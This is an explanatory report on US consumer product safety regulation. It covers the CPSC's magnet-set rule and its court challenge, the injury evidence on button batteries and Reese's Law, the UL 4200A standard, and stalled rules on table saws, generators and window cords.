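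### Harm of $51.8 million a year

In 2016 the court had objected that the Commission stopped counting injuries in mid-2012 and ignored the decline that followed. In its new analysis, the Commission included data through 2021, discussed the fall and rise in injuries at length, and based its main calculation on the most recent years, 2017 to 2021.

The court's other objection to the injury count was that 90 percent of the cases only "possibly" involved magnet sets. For the second rule, staff based the main estimate only on cases in which the notes identified a magnet set, another magnetic amusement or jewelry. The rule's wider scope made this easier, because staff no longer had to know that the magnet came from a magnet set. It was often enough that the notes mentioned a desk toy or a bracelet.

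| Treatment | Injuries a year | Approximate cost of each | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor's office or clinic | 185 | $14,000 | $2.6 million |
| Emergency department, then home | 320 | $24,000 | $7.5 million |
| Hospital admission through the emergency department | 161 | $175,000 | $28.1 million |
| Direct hospital admission | 78 | $175,000 | $13.6 million |
| All | 743 | about $70,000 | $51.8 million |

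Only the two emergency-department rows come from NEISS. A statistical model estimated the other two from injury type and patient age. Medical costs and lost work made up about 43 percent of the total. The rest was for pain and suffering, which the Commission valued using jury awards in product-liability cases.

Hospital admissions account for $41.7 million, or 80 percent of the harm, and CPSC warned that the figure of 161 might be unreliable because it came from few sampled cases. The 2014 rule had the same weakness, but admissions were a much smaller share of its total. Without any admissions, the harm would be $10.1 million. The 25-hospital study makes such a large error unlikely, because those hospitals alone admitted about 110 patients a year, nearly half of the Commission's national figure of 239.

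### Costs of $2 million to $35 million

The Commission did not know how many sets Americans were buying. It asked for sales figures when it proposed the rule, but nobody supplied them, so it used a range of 100,000 to one million products a year, with 500,000 as its central assumption.

It counted two kinds of loss. Sellers would lose $5 to $10 of profit on each product. Buyers would lose the difference between what a product was worth to them and the roughly $20 they paid for it, which economists call consumer surplus. The Commission assumed that this was $15 to $25. The total loss was therefore $20 to $35 per product:

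- 100,000 products a year: $2 million to $3.5 million
- 500,000 products a year: $10 million to $17.5 million
- 1,000,000 products a year: $20 million to $35 million

Even the highest cost is below $51.8 million. The harm is the same in all three lines because the Commission counted injuries directly, without needing to know how many products had caused them. Using the same harm figure is reasonable for 2017 to 2021, but less so for later years, because lower sales should eventually mean fewer injuries. The Commission added the lowest sales figure because a leading seller had recalled its magnets in 2022.

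The Commission also compared costs and benefits per product. If people bought 500,000 a year and kept each for two years, about 626,000 would be in use at any time. Dividing $51.8 million by that number gives $83 of harm per product per year, or about $162 over its life at a 3 percent discount rate. With other lifetimes and discount rates, the harm ranged from $144 to $180, at least four times the highest cost of $35. If sales were a million a year, the harm per product would be roughly half as large but still more than the cost.

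The consumer surplus is the weakest number because the Commission had no data for it, but the result does not depend on the exact amount. At sales of 500,000 sets, the rule's costs would exceed its benefits only if the average buyer valued a $20 set at about $115 or more. At a million sets, the threshold would be about $65. Some hobbyists may value their magnets that highly, but the average buyer is very unlikely to.

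In a separate sensitivity analysis, the Commission tested how much the unidentified magnets could change its estimate. If the rule covered all of them, they would add $167.9 million a year, for a total of $219.7 million. If it covered only a quarter, the total would be about $94 million. One table in the rule lists $167.9 million as the total, but it is an addition in both the Commission's calculation and the court's summary. Preventing two to four deaths over ten years would add another $2.1 million to $4.2 million a year.

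The court's final objection in 2016 concerned teachers and scientists. The new rule exempts magnets sold solely to educators, researchers, professionals or industrial users for their work. Its definition also drops the words "commonly used", which had troubled the court. The exemption doesn't cover hobbyists who want strong magnets to study geometry at home, and the Commission counted their loss as part of the lost consumer surplus.

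### The industry challenge

MagnetSafety.org and two hobby trade associations challenged the rule in the Tenth Circuit, the court that had struck down the first magnet rule. NCLA, the group behind the bath seat case, represented them. On March 3, 2025, three judges who had not sat on the 2016 case unanimously upheld the rule. The Commission said the challengers had failed to raise their objections to its injury data during the comment period, but Judge Moritz addressed the objections anyway.

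The challengers argued that the rise in ingestions after 2016 was only a correlation. Moritz replied that the main estimate did not depend on that trend. The Commission had used the trend to explain why many unidentified magnets probably came from products under the rule, and it had left those magnets out of the $51.8 million. This protected the rule from the objection that had defeated its predecessor, because a judge could doubt everything the Commission said about unidentified magnets and still uphold the rule.

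They also complained that the estimate included children who had swallowed a single magnet, which is usually harmless, and did not record how strong the magnets were. Moritz noted that hospital admissions made up most of the cost, and that swallowing multiple strong magnets was the most likely reason for an admission. The challengers had conceded that cases needing medical intervention were probably more expensive. Some of the $51.8 million may still come from single magnets, but probably not enough to change the result.

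The court was less convincing on enforcement. The challengers said that injuries had risen because the Commission was enforcing existing standards less vigorously. Moritz cited 20 recalls covering more than 13.8 million units between January 2010 and May 2022, but that total does not show how many recalls came after 2016, and half of the 20 involved products outside the new rule. Her second reason was stronger. A recall comes after a product is in people's homes, and it applies only to particular companies. The challengers themselves had pointed out that imitations of one recalled product were still for sale online.

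The groups called the Commission's cost estimates "mere guesswork". Moritz relied on a 2021 Supreme Court decision, *Federal Communications Commission v. Prometheus Radio Project*, which allowed an agency to make a reasonable prediction from limited evidence when it had asked for better data and received none. Sellers were the most likely to have sales figures, so they were in a poor position to complain that the data were missing. She also rejected the claim that the Commission had ignored individuals who wanted the magnets for education or research, because its estimate of lost value included those uses.

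The six voluntary standards were inadequate even together, because none limited the strength of magnets in sets for people aged 14 and up. Moritz called this a "gaping hole" that would remain even with full compliance. The challengers were right, though, that standards can each be inadequate alone but work well together.

Their last objection to the rule itself was that it covered jewelry but not home and kitchen magnets, which caused a similar number of injuries. The sampled emergency cases included 54 involving jewelry and 51 involving home and kitchen products. The Commission had explained that a magnet in a shower curtain is less noticeable and less appealing to a child, and that adults are less likely to give it to a child to play with, and the court accepted this explanation.

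The groups also argued that the law limiting the president's power to remove commissioners was unconstitutional. The government came to agree after oral argument, but the court followed its own earlier decision and rejected the claim.

Both the 2016 and 2025 panels described their review as very deferential to the agency. The main difference was what the Commission had written. Moritz acknowledged that "the data supporting the final rule is not perfect", but the Commission had said so itself and shown that the benefits exceeded the costs across a wide range of assumptions. The Commission could have done much of this in 2014, but the stronger evidence that removing the sets reduced injuries was not yet available, because it came partly from the years when the court's first decision had let them return.

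### Injuries since 2022

There is little evidence yet on whether the second rule has reduced injuries. CPSC's series ends in 2021. In an October 2023 interview about the 25-hospital research, a researcher hoped that injuries had gone down but did not know whether they had (Contemporary Pediatrics, 2023).

A review published in May 2025 covered 96 studies from six continents. HealthDay's *Pediatric Magnet Ingestion Rates Still High* (2025) reported the review's conclusion that ingestions remained high worldwide and had increased despite national policies. The studies dated from 2002 to 2024, so most of that period came before the American rule. Good Morning America's *Kids swallowing magnets despite stricter safety rules* cited the review's range of 522 to 2,000 American cases a year and noted that better reporting may have affected the numbers. Because that range covers many years, it doesn't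 show how cases changed after 2022.

Any decline would probably take time. The rule did not remove magnets that families already owned, and it let shops sell stock made before the deadline. After most sellers left the market in 2012, the annual estimate took until about 2015 to reach its lowest published level. Some buyers can also order directly from overseas sellers, although CPSC expected these imports to be a small fraction of earlier sales. NEISS also has a new sample of hospitals, so researchers will have to separate any effect of the rule from the effect of counting injuries at different hospitals.

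## Button batteries: from industry codes to Reese's Law, 2010 to 2024

Button batteries are the small, round, single-cell batteries in watches, remote controls and musical greeting cards. The larger, flatter ones, usually about 20 mm across, are also called coin batteries. Like strong magnets, they injure young children internally when swallowed, and the first symptoms look like an ordinary illness, but a single battery is enough to cause injury. The Commission had to make the section 9 findings twice to regulate magnets, but for batteries Congress passed Reese's Law, which let the Commission make a revised voluntary standard, UL 4200A, binding without those findings.

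### How a lodged battery burns the esophagus

A battery delivers current only when something that conducts electricity joins its two terminals. In a remote control, the circuit does this. When a battery sticks in the esophagus, the tube from the throat to the stomach, the moist tissue pressed against it closes the circuit instead. The current splits water in the tissue fluid, and at the negative terminal this produces hydroxide:

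2 H₂O + 2 e⁻ → H₂ + 2 OH⁻

Hydroxide makes drain cleaner caustic. *Button battery ingestion in children is potentially fatal* explains that hydroxide gradually liquefies the esophagus and the tissue around it.

Litovitz (2010), in *Emerging Battery-Ingestion Hazard*, argued that swallowed batteries do more damage through their electric current than by leaking, which doctors once suspected was the main cause. The evidence was that the worst injuries came from lithium coin cells, which contain only a mildly irritating liquid. These cells supply 3 volts, twice as much as other button batteries, and more current, so they produce hydroxide faster. At 20 mm, they are also wide enough to lodge in a small child's esophagus, where the hydroxide collects in one spot. Batteries that reach the stomach usually pass through without harm. A "dead" coin battery can still burn a child, although new ones were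 about three times as likely to cause a significant injury.

Tissue can begin to die within 15 minutes. According to *Battery Ingestion in Children, an Ongoing Challenge*, the damage can reach the outer muscle in 30 minutes and become severe in two hours. It can continue for days or weeks after a doctor removes the battery, because alkali remains in the weakened tissue. The burn may open a passage into the windpipe (a fistula), which happened in 35 of the 73 severe, nonfatal cases that Litovitz collected. In nine of her 13 fatal cases, the child bled to death after the burn reached a major artery, and such bleeding could start as late as 18 days after removal.

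Two hours is very little time to get a child to an operating room, even if a parent sees the child swallow the battery. Only one of the 13 fatal ingestions had a witness, and doctors missed the diagnosis in seven of them because the children had symptoms such as fever, coughing and vomiting. Better treatment could therefore have saved only some of these children, and saving the others would have required keeping them from swallowing the battery in the first place.

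### The poison-center studies of 2010

Toby Litovitz, a doctor at the National Capital Poison Center in Washington, had much of the evidence because the center had run a telephone hotline for swallowed batteries since 1982. Her team published two papers in the journal Pediatrics in 2010. The first used 56,535 reports to American poison centers from 1985 to 2009 and 8,648 hotline cases from 1990 to 2008.

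Reported ingestions fluctuated between 6.3 and 15.1 a year per million people, without a clear trend, but their outcomes got much worse. Major injuries and deaths rose from 0.066 percent of cases in 1985–1987 to 0.443 percent in 2007–2009, a 6.7-fold increase. At about 3,600 reported ingestions a year, the later rate means roughly 16 major injuries and deaths annually.

Judging by the hotline data, larger lithium batteries were probably the reason. Batteries 20 to 25 mm across rose from 1 percent of the button batteries people swallowed in the early 1990s to 18 percent in 2008, as manufacturers put lithium coin cells into more household products. Among children under six who swallowed one of these large batteries, 12.6 percent suffered a major injury or died. None of the 1,340 people with known outcomes who swallowed zinc-air batteries, the kind used in hearing aids, had a major injury.

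These numbers have several weaknesses. People call a specialist hotline more readily when a case looks serious, so the true rate among all children who swallow a large battery is probably lower than 12.6 percent. Callers could give the battery's diameter in only about 60 percent of cases. The share of major and fatal outcomes also doubled for all poisons over the same years, so part of the 6.7-fold increase may reflect a change in which cases people reported. Because nearly every large battery contained lithium, Litovitz could not separate the effect of size from the effect of chemistry. This last problem hardly matters to a designer or regulator, since the same batteries are dangerous either way.

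*Preventing Battery Ingestions* (Litovitz, Whitaker and Clark, 2010) examined where children under six had found the batteries they swallowed. In 61.8 percent of cases with a known source, the child took the battery directly from a product. In another 29.8 percent the battery was loose, and in 8.2 percent it came from the packaging. The 20 mm lithium cells these children swallowed were most often intended for remote controls.

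The paper concluded that every battery-powered household product should need a tool or a child-resistant lock to open, and criticized the belief that only toys have to be safe for children. It estimated that manufacturers could prevent more than half of serious cases and deaths this way. The estimate was optimistic because it assumed that locked compartments would never fail and that serious cases came from the same sources as ordinary ones. The paper did not examine what the change would cost. Although an electrical manufacturers' association had paid for part of the hotline, industry bias is unlikely to explain the result, because the proposal went against the interests of companies that would have to redesign their products.

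### What the emergency-room numbers add

National estimates from NEISS, the Commission's hospital sample, confirmed that the problem was large. *Coin size lithium batteries can cause serious injury* (Reilly, 2013) cited a study that estimated one battery-related emergency visit by a child or teenager every three hours. *New Study Finds Battery-Related Injuries in Children More than Doubled* (Nationwide Children's Hospital, 2022) gave an estimate of one every 75 minutes for 2010 to 2019, or 70,322 visits over the decade (95 percent confidence interval, 51,275 to 89,369). Button batteries accounted for 84.7 percent of the visits in which hospital staff had described the battery type.

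Much of the increase in injuries probably happened before the 2010s, although the hospital's headline said that they had more than doubled "in recent decade". The average for the two decades before 2010 was one visit every three hours, or about 2,900 a year, but Reilly also reported nearly 6,000 visits for button batteries in 2009 alone. If button batteries caused 84.7 percent of all visits in the 2010s, they caused about 5,960 a year, about the same as in 2009.

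Poison-center reports show a similar plateau, with 11.1 ingestions per million people in 2009 and 10.46 in 2019. The 2019 figure comes from *A Review of Button Battery Ingestions in Children*. Contemporary Pediatrics' *Hospitalizations from battery exposure increased from 2010 to 2017* reports that, within the decade, emergency visits rose until 2017 and then fell. When Congress took up the matter, there was therefore much stronger evidence that button batteries were dangerous than that injuries were still increasing.

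Deaths are harder to count. The Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Safety Standard for Button Cell or Coin Batteries and Consumer Products* (2023), the rule on warnings for battery packages, reports 32 American deaths from January 2011 through March 2023, or two to three a year. Its breakdown by period leaves none for 2011 through 2015, which is hard to believe, so the total is probably too low. The poison center's list grew from 13 deaths in 2009 to 71 by May 2023, though it may include some from other countries. Dikkers and Ebels (2025), in *Morbidity and mortality from ingested button batteries higher than generally known*, note that nobody knows the worldwide number.

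The Commission was still in a better position than it had been with magnets. It estimated that people made 54,300 emergency visits between 2011 and 2021 after swallowing button batteries or putting them in their noses or ears. Hospital staff often recorded that the object was a button battery, whereas they had rarely recorded what kind of product a magnet came from. A section 9 rule on batteries might well have survived in court, but it would have had to cover thousands of different products, and the Commission would have needed to estimate the cost of redesigning them.

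### What industry did without a law

Toy makers had required locked battery compartments long before the 2010 papers, and that requirement became law with the rest of F963 in 2009. The 2017 edition added warnings about button batteries. Other products, including remote controls that toddlers also pick up, had no equivalent federal rule.

Battery makers mostly worked on packaging and information. Their voluntary standard, ANSI C18.3M, covered lithium battery markings and packaging, but it put the warning on the back of the package. In 2011, a public campaign called "Battery Controlled" began telling parents about the danger. Emergency visits fell six years later, so it is hard to credit the campaign with much of the decline. Stronger packaging could also prevent only a small share of ingestions, since about 8 percent of young children in the hotline study had taken the battery from a package.

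Some manufacturers also coat coin batteries with a bitter substance, hoping children will spit them out. The coating may work if a child holds the battery in the mouth for a moment, but not if the child swallows it at once, and a coated battery can still burn the esophagus. Reese's Purpose, the campaign group that grew out of the Hamsmith case, works with Energizer on its Child Shield batteries but warns that Energizer's other lines lack the same protective features.

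UL 4200A came closest to what the poison-center doctors had asked for. It applied to ordinary household products, and its 2020 version required a battery compartment that a child could not easily open, along with tests that imitated rough handling. Its gaps included a title that limited it to lithium batteries and an exception to the rule that screws must stay attached to the battery cover. Manufacturers of audio, video and computer equipment often used a different voluntary standard, UL 62368-1, which had its own battery requirements.

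It is unclear how many companies followed UL 4200A while it was voluntary. Two trade associations for electronics makers told the Commission in 2023 that they knew of no incidents with products certified to the existing test for battery access. That is weak evidence, because emergency-room notes seldom record a brand, let alone a certification. The Commission's staff tested products themselves and found several with locks that were supposed to need two separate movements but opened with a single push. The injury data also suggest that some companies did not follow the standard, since children were still getting batteries out of products a decade after doctors had described the problem and its solution.

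### Australia's voluntary code

Australia moved from a voluntary code to binding standards shortly before the United States. Its 2016 industry code asked suppliers to secure battery compartments and warn customers. The national regulator, the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission, concluded that the code had not made products safe enough. The government issued mandatory standards in December 2020 and gave businesses until June 2022 to comply. Hamsmith (2021), who reported that three Australian children had died, cited the new standards when she asked the US Senate for similar ones.

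The Australian rule for products drew on existing voluntary standards, including international ones for electric toys and for audio and video equipment. This was practical because manufacturers and laboratories already knew them. When the American Commission reviewed the same standards in 2023, it found that none met the requirements of Reese's Law on its own. For example, several lacked a strict enough drop test. Both countries made privately written specifications binding, but the United States first got one of them rewritten.

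### Reese Hamsmith and the campaign for a federal law

In October 2020, Reese Hamsmith, a 16-month-old in Lubbock, Texas, seemed to have a cold. Her pediatrician diagnosed croup, a common mistake when a child has swallowed a button battery. Her parents then noticed that a battery was missing from a remote control and took her to an emergency room, where surgeons removed it from her esophagus. She went home after a few days, but the burn had opened a hole between her esophagus and windpipe. Surgeons closed the hole on December 1, but she could not breathe without a tube, and she died on December 17, at 18 months.

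Her mother, Trista Hamsmith, founded Reese's Purpose and took the case to Congress. Jodey Arrington, Lubbock's Republican representative, called himself an "ardent limited-government and less-regulation guy" in the debate printed in the Congressional Record's *Reese's Law* (2022). He had first gone to the Commission, where officials agreed that the risk was serious but told him that a rule would take three to five years. The estimate was realistic, since the Commission had needed almost six years to replace the magnet rule that the court struck down.

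Arrington then joined two Democrats, Robin Kelly of Illinois and Ted Lieu of California, to introduce the bill on September 21, 2021. Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, introduced the Senate version that November, on the day Hamsmith testified to their subcommittee. *Blumenthal & Blackburn Introduce Legislation to Protect Kids from Ingesting Button Batteries*, from Blumenthal's office, listed the American Academy of Pediatrics, Consumer Reports, Kids In Danger and the Consumer Federation of America among the bill's supporters. Blackburn emphasized cheap and counterfeit imports, especially from China, which gave the bill an appeal beyond the usual advocates of regulation.

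Hamsmith also cited the pediatricians' research in her written testimony to Congress. The finding that 61.8 percent of the batteries came from products supported her request for secure compartments instead of more advice to parents. Other numbers in the campaign were less reliable. She estimated 36,000 ingestions a year by assuming that poison centers heard about only 11 percent of cases, but she also repeated the estimate of one every three hours, or about 2,900 a year. She and Arrington both mentioned a 93 percent increase in emergency visits during the pandemic. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Reese's Law* (2022) shows that this number covered only children aged five to nine, from March to September 2020. Nearly all the severe injuries in the poison-center data were in children under four.

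None of this slowed the bill, because Congress, unlike the Commission, does not have to support its decisions with substantial evidence. Legislators only needed to believe that the hazard was real and fixable at reasonable cost. The medical evidence and the record of the toy standard were good enough to support both beliefs.

Toy makers strongly supported the bill. The Toy Association's *Toy Association Priority Battery Safety Bill Moves to President Biden's Desk* (2022) says that the association testified in the Senate about battery safety and urged the Commission to apply the toy industry's approach to other products. The bill would cost the association's members little, because it exempted toys that met the existing toy standard, and it would reduce injuries from a hazard that the public associates with toys. PPAI's *Senate Passes Button Cell Battery Regulations, Heads to President's Desk*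 lists Hallmark as another supporter. Hallmark makes musical greeting cards, so it had more to lose from a new rule, although a large company can usually absorb testing costs more easily than a small competitor.

Hamsmith testified again in May 2022, this time to a House subcommittee. The subcommittee approved the bill 21 to 0 in June, and the full committee approved it 54 to 0 in July. The House passed it on July 27, the Senate passed it on August 2, and President Biden signed it on August 16, twenty months after Reese died.

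In *Statement of Commissioner Peter A. Feldman on Reese's Law Taking Effect* (Feldman, 2023), Commissioner Peter Feldman credited bereaved families, and Hamsmith in particular, for the law. The timing partly supports him. When Kelly introduced the bill, the main medical evidence had been public for more than eleven years and dozens of children had already died, so the data and the deaths had not been enough. But Hamsmith also had advantages that a campaigner in 2010 would have lacked. Toy makers had shown for years that secure compartments were practical, Australia had just made its rules binding, and no major industry group publicly fought the bill. One successful campaign cannot show how much each of these contributed.

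### What Reese's Law says

Section 2(a) of Reese's Law gave the Commission one year to issue a standard. The standard had to require battery compartments that would "eliminate or adequately reduce" the risk to children aged six or younger, including during foreseeable misuse, and warnings on packages, in manuals and, where practicable, on the products themselves. Congress limited the standard to these requirements. The Commission would follow the ordinary procedure of the Administrative Procedure Act, and the standard would have the same force as a section 9 rule.

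Under section 2(d) of Reese's Law, the Commission did not have to write its own standard for a product if a voluntary standard met all the requirements of section 2(a). The voluntary standard had to be in effect when the Commission made its decision, or take effect within 180 days of the law's enactment. The Commission did not have to consider how many manufacturers followed it.

This provision of *Reese's Law* (2022) reversed the effect of the 1981 amendments by making an adequate voluntary standard the federal rule, where previously it would have blocked one. Manufacturers could no longer avoid regulation by improving UL 4200A, but they could influence the regulation's content.

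Revisions to UL 4200A become law in almost the same way as revisions to the toy standard, with the same 90-day limit for objections and 180-day wait. Section 2(g) also lets the Commission change the standard at any time through ordinary rulemaking.

**Packaging.** From February 12, 2023, Section 3 required child-resistant packaging for button batteries sold alone or packed separately with a product. It applied the existing test for medicines and household chemicals, so the Commission did not have to issue a rule first. Batteries that met the marking and packaging provisions of the industry standard, ANSI C18.3M, were exempt, so a company could in effect choose between the government's packaging test and the industry's.

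Section 4 of Reese's Law exempted any toy for children under 14 that met the battery requirements of the federal toy standard. Children's products that are not toys, such as light-up shoes, had to meet the new rule. Congress presumably considered toys safe enough already, because the bill was modeled on the toy standard. Five months after the law passed, the Consumer Product Safety Commission proposed stricter requirements for all other products. It acknowledged in *CPSC Proposes Strong New Safety Standard for Button Cell and Coin Batteries* that the toy standard would also need an upgrade to protect children. The exemption therefore risked leaving toys with weaker rules than television remotes, and the Commission proposed tightening the toy rule in August 2024.

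Section 6 of Reese's Law applied the new requirements only to products and packages that companies made or imported after the requirements took effect. Shops could still sell their old stock, and the law did not cover the remote controls already in people's homes.

### How the Commission's proposal changed UL 4200A

In February 2023, the Consumer Product Safety Commission published its proposal, *Safety Standard and Notification Requirements for Button Cell or Coin Batteries*, which concluded that no existing voluntary standard fully met Reese's Law. The Commission therefore combined parts of several standards into a proposed federal standard. For instance, it took the twisting, pulling and pressing tests from the toy standard and required ten drops for every product, regardless of weight.

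If UL did nothing, this text would become law. UL's committee started voting on a revision in April, voted on a new draft in July, and published the result on August 30. Congress's deadline had passed two weeks earlier, but the act had no penalty for missing it. Section 2(d) allowed the Commission to use any standard in effect when it made its decision, including one that had not existed when Congress passed the act.

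| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| February 9, 2023 | The Commission publishes its own proposed standard |
| April and July 2023 | UL's committee votes on revisions to UL 4200A |
| August 16, 2023 | Congress's one-year deadline passes |
| August 30, 2023 | UL publishes the 2023 version |
| September 8, 2023 | The Commission votes 4–0 to accept it |
| October 23, 2023 | The regulation takes effect for newly made or imported products |
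| December 20, 2023 | Children's products need tests by an independent laboratory |
| March 19, 2024 | A grace period for enforcement ends |
| September 21, 2024 | Warnings become mandatory on newly made or imported battery packages |

The revision adopted most of what the Consumer Product Safety Commission wanted. The Commission's *Safety Standard for Button Cell or Coin Batteries and Consumer Products* (2023), the companion to the battery-package rule, describes the two largest shortcomings of the 2020 version.

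The standard requires screws that stay attached, because people who change a battery sometimes lose the screw or decide not to put it back. The 2020 version made an exception for large panels on large devices, but the Commission could not tell which products the exception covered. The 2023 version limits its exceptions to products whose batteries consumers are not meant to replace. These products must either have several layers that have to be removed with a tool, as a desktop computer does, or be suitable for opening only at a professional service center.

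Watchmakers had asked for this kind of allowance, arguing that their products were small and that only professionals opened them. The Commission granted it for watches that need a special tool to open, but said a watch with an ordinary screw would not qualify because anyone can open it at home.

The other shortcoming was in the drop test. The old version required ten drops for hand-held products and three for portable ones, but the Commission worried that laboratories would disagree about which products were hand-held and which were portable. UL kept both numbers and defined the categories more clearly. Hand-held products are now those that weigh no more than 4.5 kg and that people are likely to hold during use. Portable products are those that weigh no more than 18 kg and that people carry but do not operate on the move. The Commission gave up its plan to require ten drops for all products,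 so manufacturers got a milder requirement than it had proposed. This probably reduces safety only slightly, since people drop remote controls far more often than they drop heavy appliances.

UL also raised the force, from 45 to 50 newtons, used to test whether a child could reach the battery. Electronics makers objected that the higher number came from a standard for toys, which children handle constantly. The Commission replied that most batteries in its incident data had come from consumer products, including ones not meant for children. Litovitz and colleagues had made the same argument thirteen years earlier.

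Cheit had found a similar pattern with gas heaters, where a private committee adopted an important safety device only after the Commission required it. With batteries, UL acted before the federal rule was final, but it knew that some federal rule was coming. The ASTM toy committee was also considering changes to its battery requirements in 2023, but toys were exempt from Reese's Law, and the Commission found that the committee's draft still fell short on drops and other points. This contrast suggests that the statute put pressure on UL, although the two committees differed in other ways too.

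The Commission had proposed using a separate power in the CPSA to require sellers to give customers safety information about batteries before purchase, both online and in shops. It left this requirement out of the final rule, though UL 4200A included some of the same information.

### What the compartment tests require

| Part of the test | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Opening | A tool, or at least two independent movements at the same time; a twist-off cover must turn at least 90 degrees |
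| Screws | They stay attached to the cover or the product, with the exceptions described above |
| Preparation | The product spends time in an oven, and a tester opens it, replaces the battery and closes it ten times |
| Drops | Ten for hand-held products, three for portable ones |
| Blows and pressure | An impact test, a crushing test over a large area and a pressing test over a small one |
| Twisting and pulling | Tests on parts that a child could grip with fingers or teeth, and on seams |
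| Reaching the battery | A tester pushes a probe against the compartment with a force of 50 newtons, about the weight of 5 kg |
| Batteries fixed in place | A tester pulls outward on the battery with a hook, and it must not come out |

The lock opened by two movements caused the most disagreement. Retailers wanted to keep it as an option because some products are too small for a screw. The Toy Association doubted that such locks were reliable and warned that one might look closed when it was not. A coalition of doctors and consumer groups pointed out that a child could hold a small, round product against the floor and turn it, combining a push and a twist.

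UL and the Commission responded by adding a requirement that a single finger must not be able to combine the two movements into one. The coalition also wanted a separate test to prove that the locks worked, but the Commission thought laboratories could judge this from the design. The Commission may have been too confident, because its own staff had defeated some locks that were supposed to need two movements. Testing the locks with children, as is done for medicine bottles, would have been slower and more expensive, but it would have shown directly whether children could open them.

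Zinc-air batteries and the products that use them are exempt. These batteries power hearing aids, which are medical devices outside the Commission's authority, and no commenter could name a consumer product that used them. The exemption seems safe because the hotline data include few serious injuries from these batteries.

UL 4200A did not cover packages of loose batteries, so the Commission wrote those warnings itself. They must appear on the front of the package and state that a swallowed battery can cause internal chemical burns in as little as two hours. The package must also give the number of the National Battery Ingestion Hotline, whose records supplied the evidence in 2010.

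Because the rule leaves older products in use, any effect on injuries will probably appear gradually. The Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Notice of Availability and Request for Comment* (2026) reports that UL sent the agency a new version of the standard in August 2026. The Commission gave the public 14 days to comment on whether the revision improves safety. Unless the Commission objects within its 90-day review period or sets a later date, the new text will become law in early 2027.

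## Injuries without a binding rule: table saws, window cords and batteries in toys, to 2026

Toys, magnet sets and button batteries all eventually came under binding rules. Each had documented injuries and campaigners, but so did several products that still have no mandatory standard for the hazard that caused the injuries. Comparing the two groups helps show how much injuries, campaigners and the Commission's capacity each contributed to getting a binding rule.

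### Table saws

A table saw has a circular blade that sticks up through a slot in a table, and the user pushes wood into it by hand. Stephen Gass, a patent lawyer with a doctorate in physics, invented a version whose blade stops when it touches skin. The saw puts a small electrical signal on the blade. Dry wood barely changes the signal, but a finger absorbs part of it, and the drop triggers a spring that drives an aluminum block into the teeth. The blade stops within about five milliseconds, so the user usually gets a nick instead of losing a finger.

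The large manufacturers did not adopt the invention, so Gass and his partners founded their own company, SawStop. In April 2003 they petitioned the Commission to require this kind of protection on all table saws. The Commission voted in July 2006 to begin work on a rule, then lost its quorum within days. It published an advance notice in 2011, a proposal in 2017 and a revised proposal in November 2023.

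Few people disputed that the injuries were common. The Commission projected that its 2023 proposal would prevent or lessen 49,176 injuries a year, according to a letter to senators from the National Consumers League (2026), a consumer group that supported the rule. The projected benefits were $1.28 billion to $2.32 billion a year, or roughly $26,000 to $47,000 per injury. In 2017, the Commission had estimated that blade injuries cost society about $4 billion a year in total. The 2022 magnet rule, by comparison, was based on 743 injuries a year and $51.8 million in harm.

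UL's voluntary standard for table saws required better blade guards from about 2010, but Commission staff found no clear change in injuries through 2015. Woodworkers have to take the guard off for some cuts, and it gives no protection while it is off.

The Power Tool Institute, the manufacturers' trade group, objected to the cost and to SawStop's patents. The Commission itself expected that the cheapest saws could more than double in price. Anyone who wanted the protection could already buy a SawStop, and the users were mostly adults who could see the blade. SawStop held about a hundred patents and enforced them. Bosch introduced a saw that pulled the blade below the table on contact with skin, and in 2017 SawStop won an order barring its import. Under a federal rule, every other manufacturer might have needed a license from SawStop.

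In February 2024, SawStop offered to give up one important patent once a rule took effect. Its competitors replied that it still had many others. The objection was serious, because section 9 requires the Commission to consider harm to competition. But it was getting weaker, because SawStop filed its earliest patents around 2000 and an American patent normally lasts 20 years from filing. The Commission could also have allowed a long transition period.

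In August 2024, CPSC's *Semiannual Regulatory Agenda* (2024) still listed the table saw rule as active. The Commission dropped it and five other proposals on August 20, 2025, in its *Statement on the Withdrawal of Costly, Unsupported, and Anti-Competitive Rulemakings* (2025). A week later, Acting Chairman Peter A. Feldman said that the saw proposal had "risked creating a government-sanctioned monopoly" (*Remarks of Acting Chairman Peter A. Feldman*, 2025). Neither document disputed the injury estimate. In the formal notice, the Commission said only that it no longer intended to issue final rules on these proposals, and the National Consumers League complained about this.

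Injury numbers therefore cannot explain why magnets got a rule and saws did not. The saw campaign differed in that its best-known advocate stood to profit from a rule and most of the victims were adults. Congress also never ordered a saw rule, so the proposal had to satisfy section 9 and keep the support of most commissioners through 22 years of turnover.

Portable generators show that even a high death toll may not lead to a binding rule. Carbon monoxide from their exhaust killed an average of 74 people a year between 2004 and 2021, according to CPSC's *Statement of Regulatory Priorities*. Button batteries killed two or three a year. The Commission began work on generators in 2006 and proposed a limit on emissions in 2016. Industry published two standards with different solutions in 2018, and the Commission's staff took until 2022 to evaluate them. The staff found that one worked better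 than the other and that few generators met either. The Commission then estimated that its revised proposal would return about $7 in benefits for every $1 of cost, but by its own timetable it would still be preparing data for public comment in May 2026. So few manufacturers followed the voluntary standards that they did not legally block the rule, but they added several years to the agency's work.

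### Window cords

About nine children under five strangled to death in window blind cords each year, according to CPSC. The industry had had a voluntary standard since 1996, but for two decades it relied mainly on warnings and on devices that break a loop or hold it tight. The 2018 edition no longer allowed cords within a child's reach on stock blinds, which shops sell ready-made, but it still allowed them on custom blinds, which companies make to order.

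By then the Commission had been considering its own rule for several years. Parents' groups and consumer advocates had petitioned it in 2013, and CPSC's *Corded Window Coverings; Request for Comments and Information* (2015) opened the process. Consumer Federation of America's *CPSC Cuts Cords* (2022) reported that the Commission approved the final rule 4–0 on November 2, 2022. The rule applied the industry's own requirements for stock blinds to custom ones and gave manufacturers 180 days to comply. Canada had already eliminated hazardous cords on all window coverings that year, and the rule cited the affordable substitutes that had appeared there.

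The Window Covering Manufacturers Association sued, and the federal appeals court in Washington struck down the rule on September 12, 2023. According to a blog post by Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, the court found that the Commission had not let the public see some of the injury data it relied on, had made errors in its analysis of costs and benefits, and had set an arbitrary 180-day deadline. The court rejected two of the industry's other arguments, including the claim that the Commission had ignored improvements to the voluntary standard. Bloomberg Law's *CPSC's Cordless Window Blind Rule Thrown Out by D.C. Circuit* (2023) put the projected benefits at about $23 million, small enough for mistakes to matter. Seven weeks before the decision, CPSC's *Semiannual Regulatory Agenda* (2023) listed the petition on cords among its completed actions.

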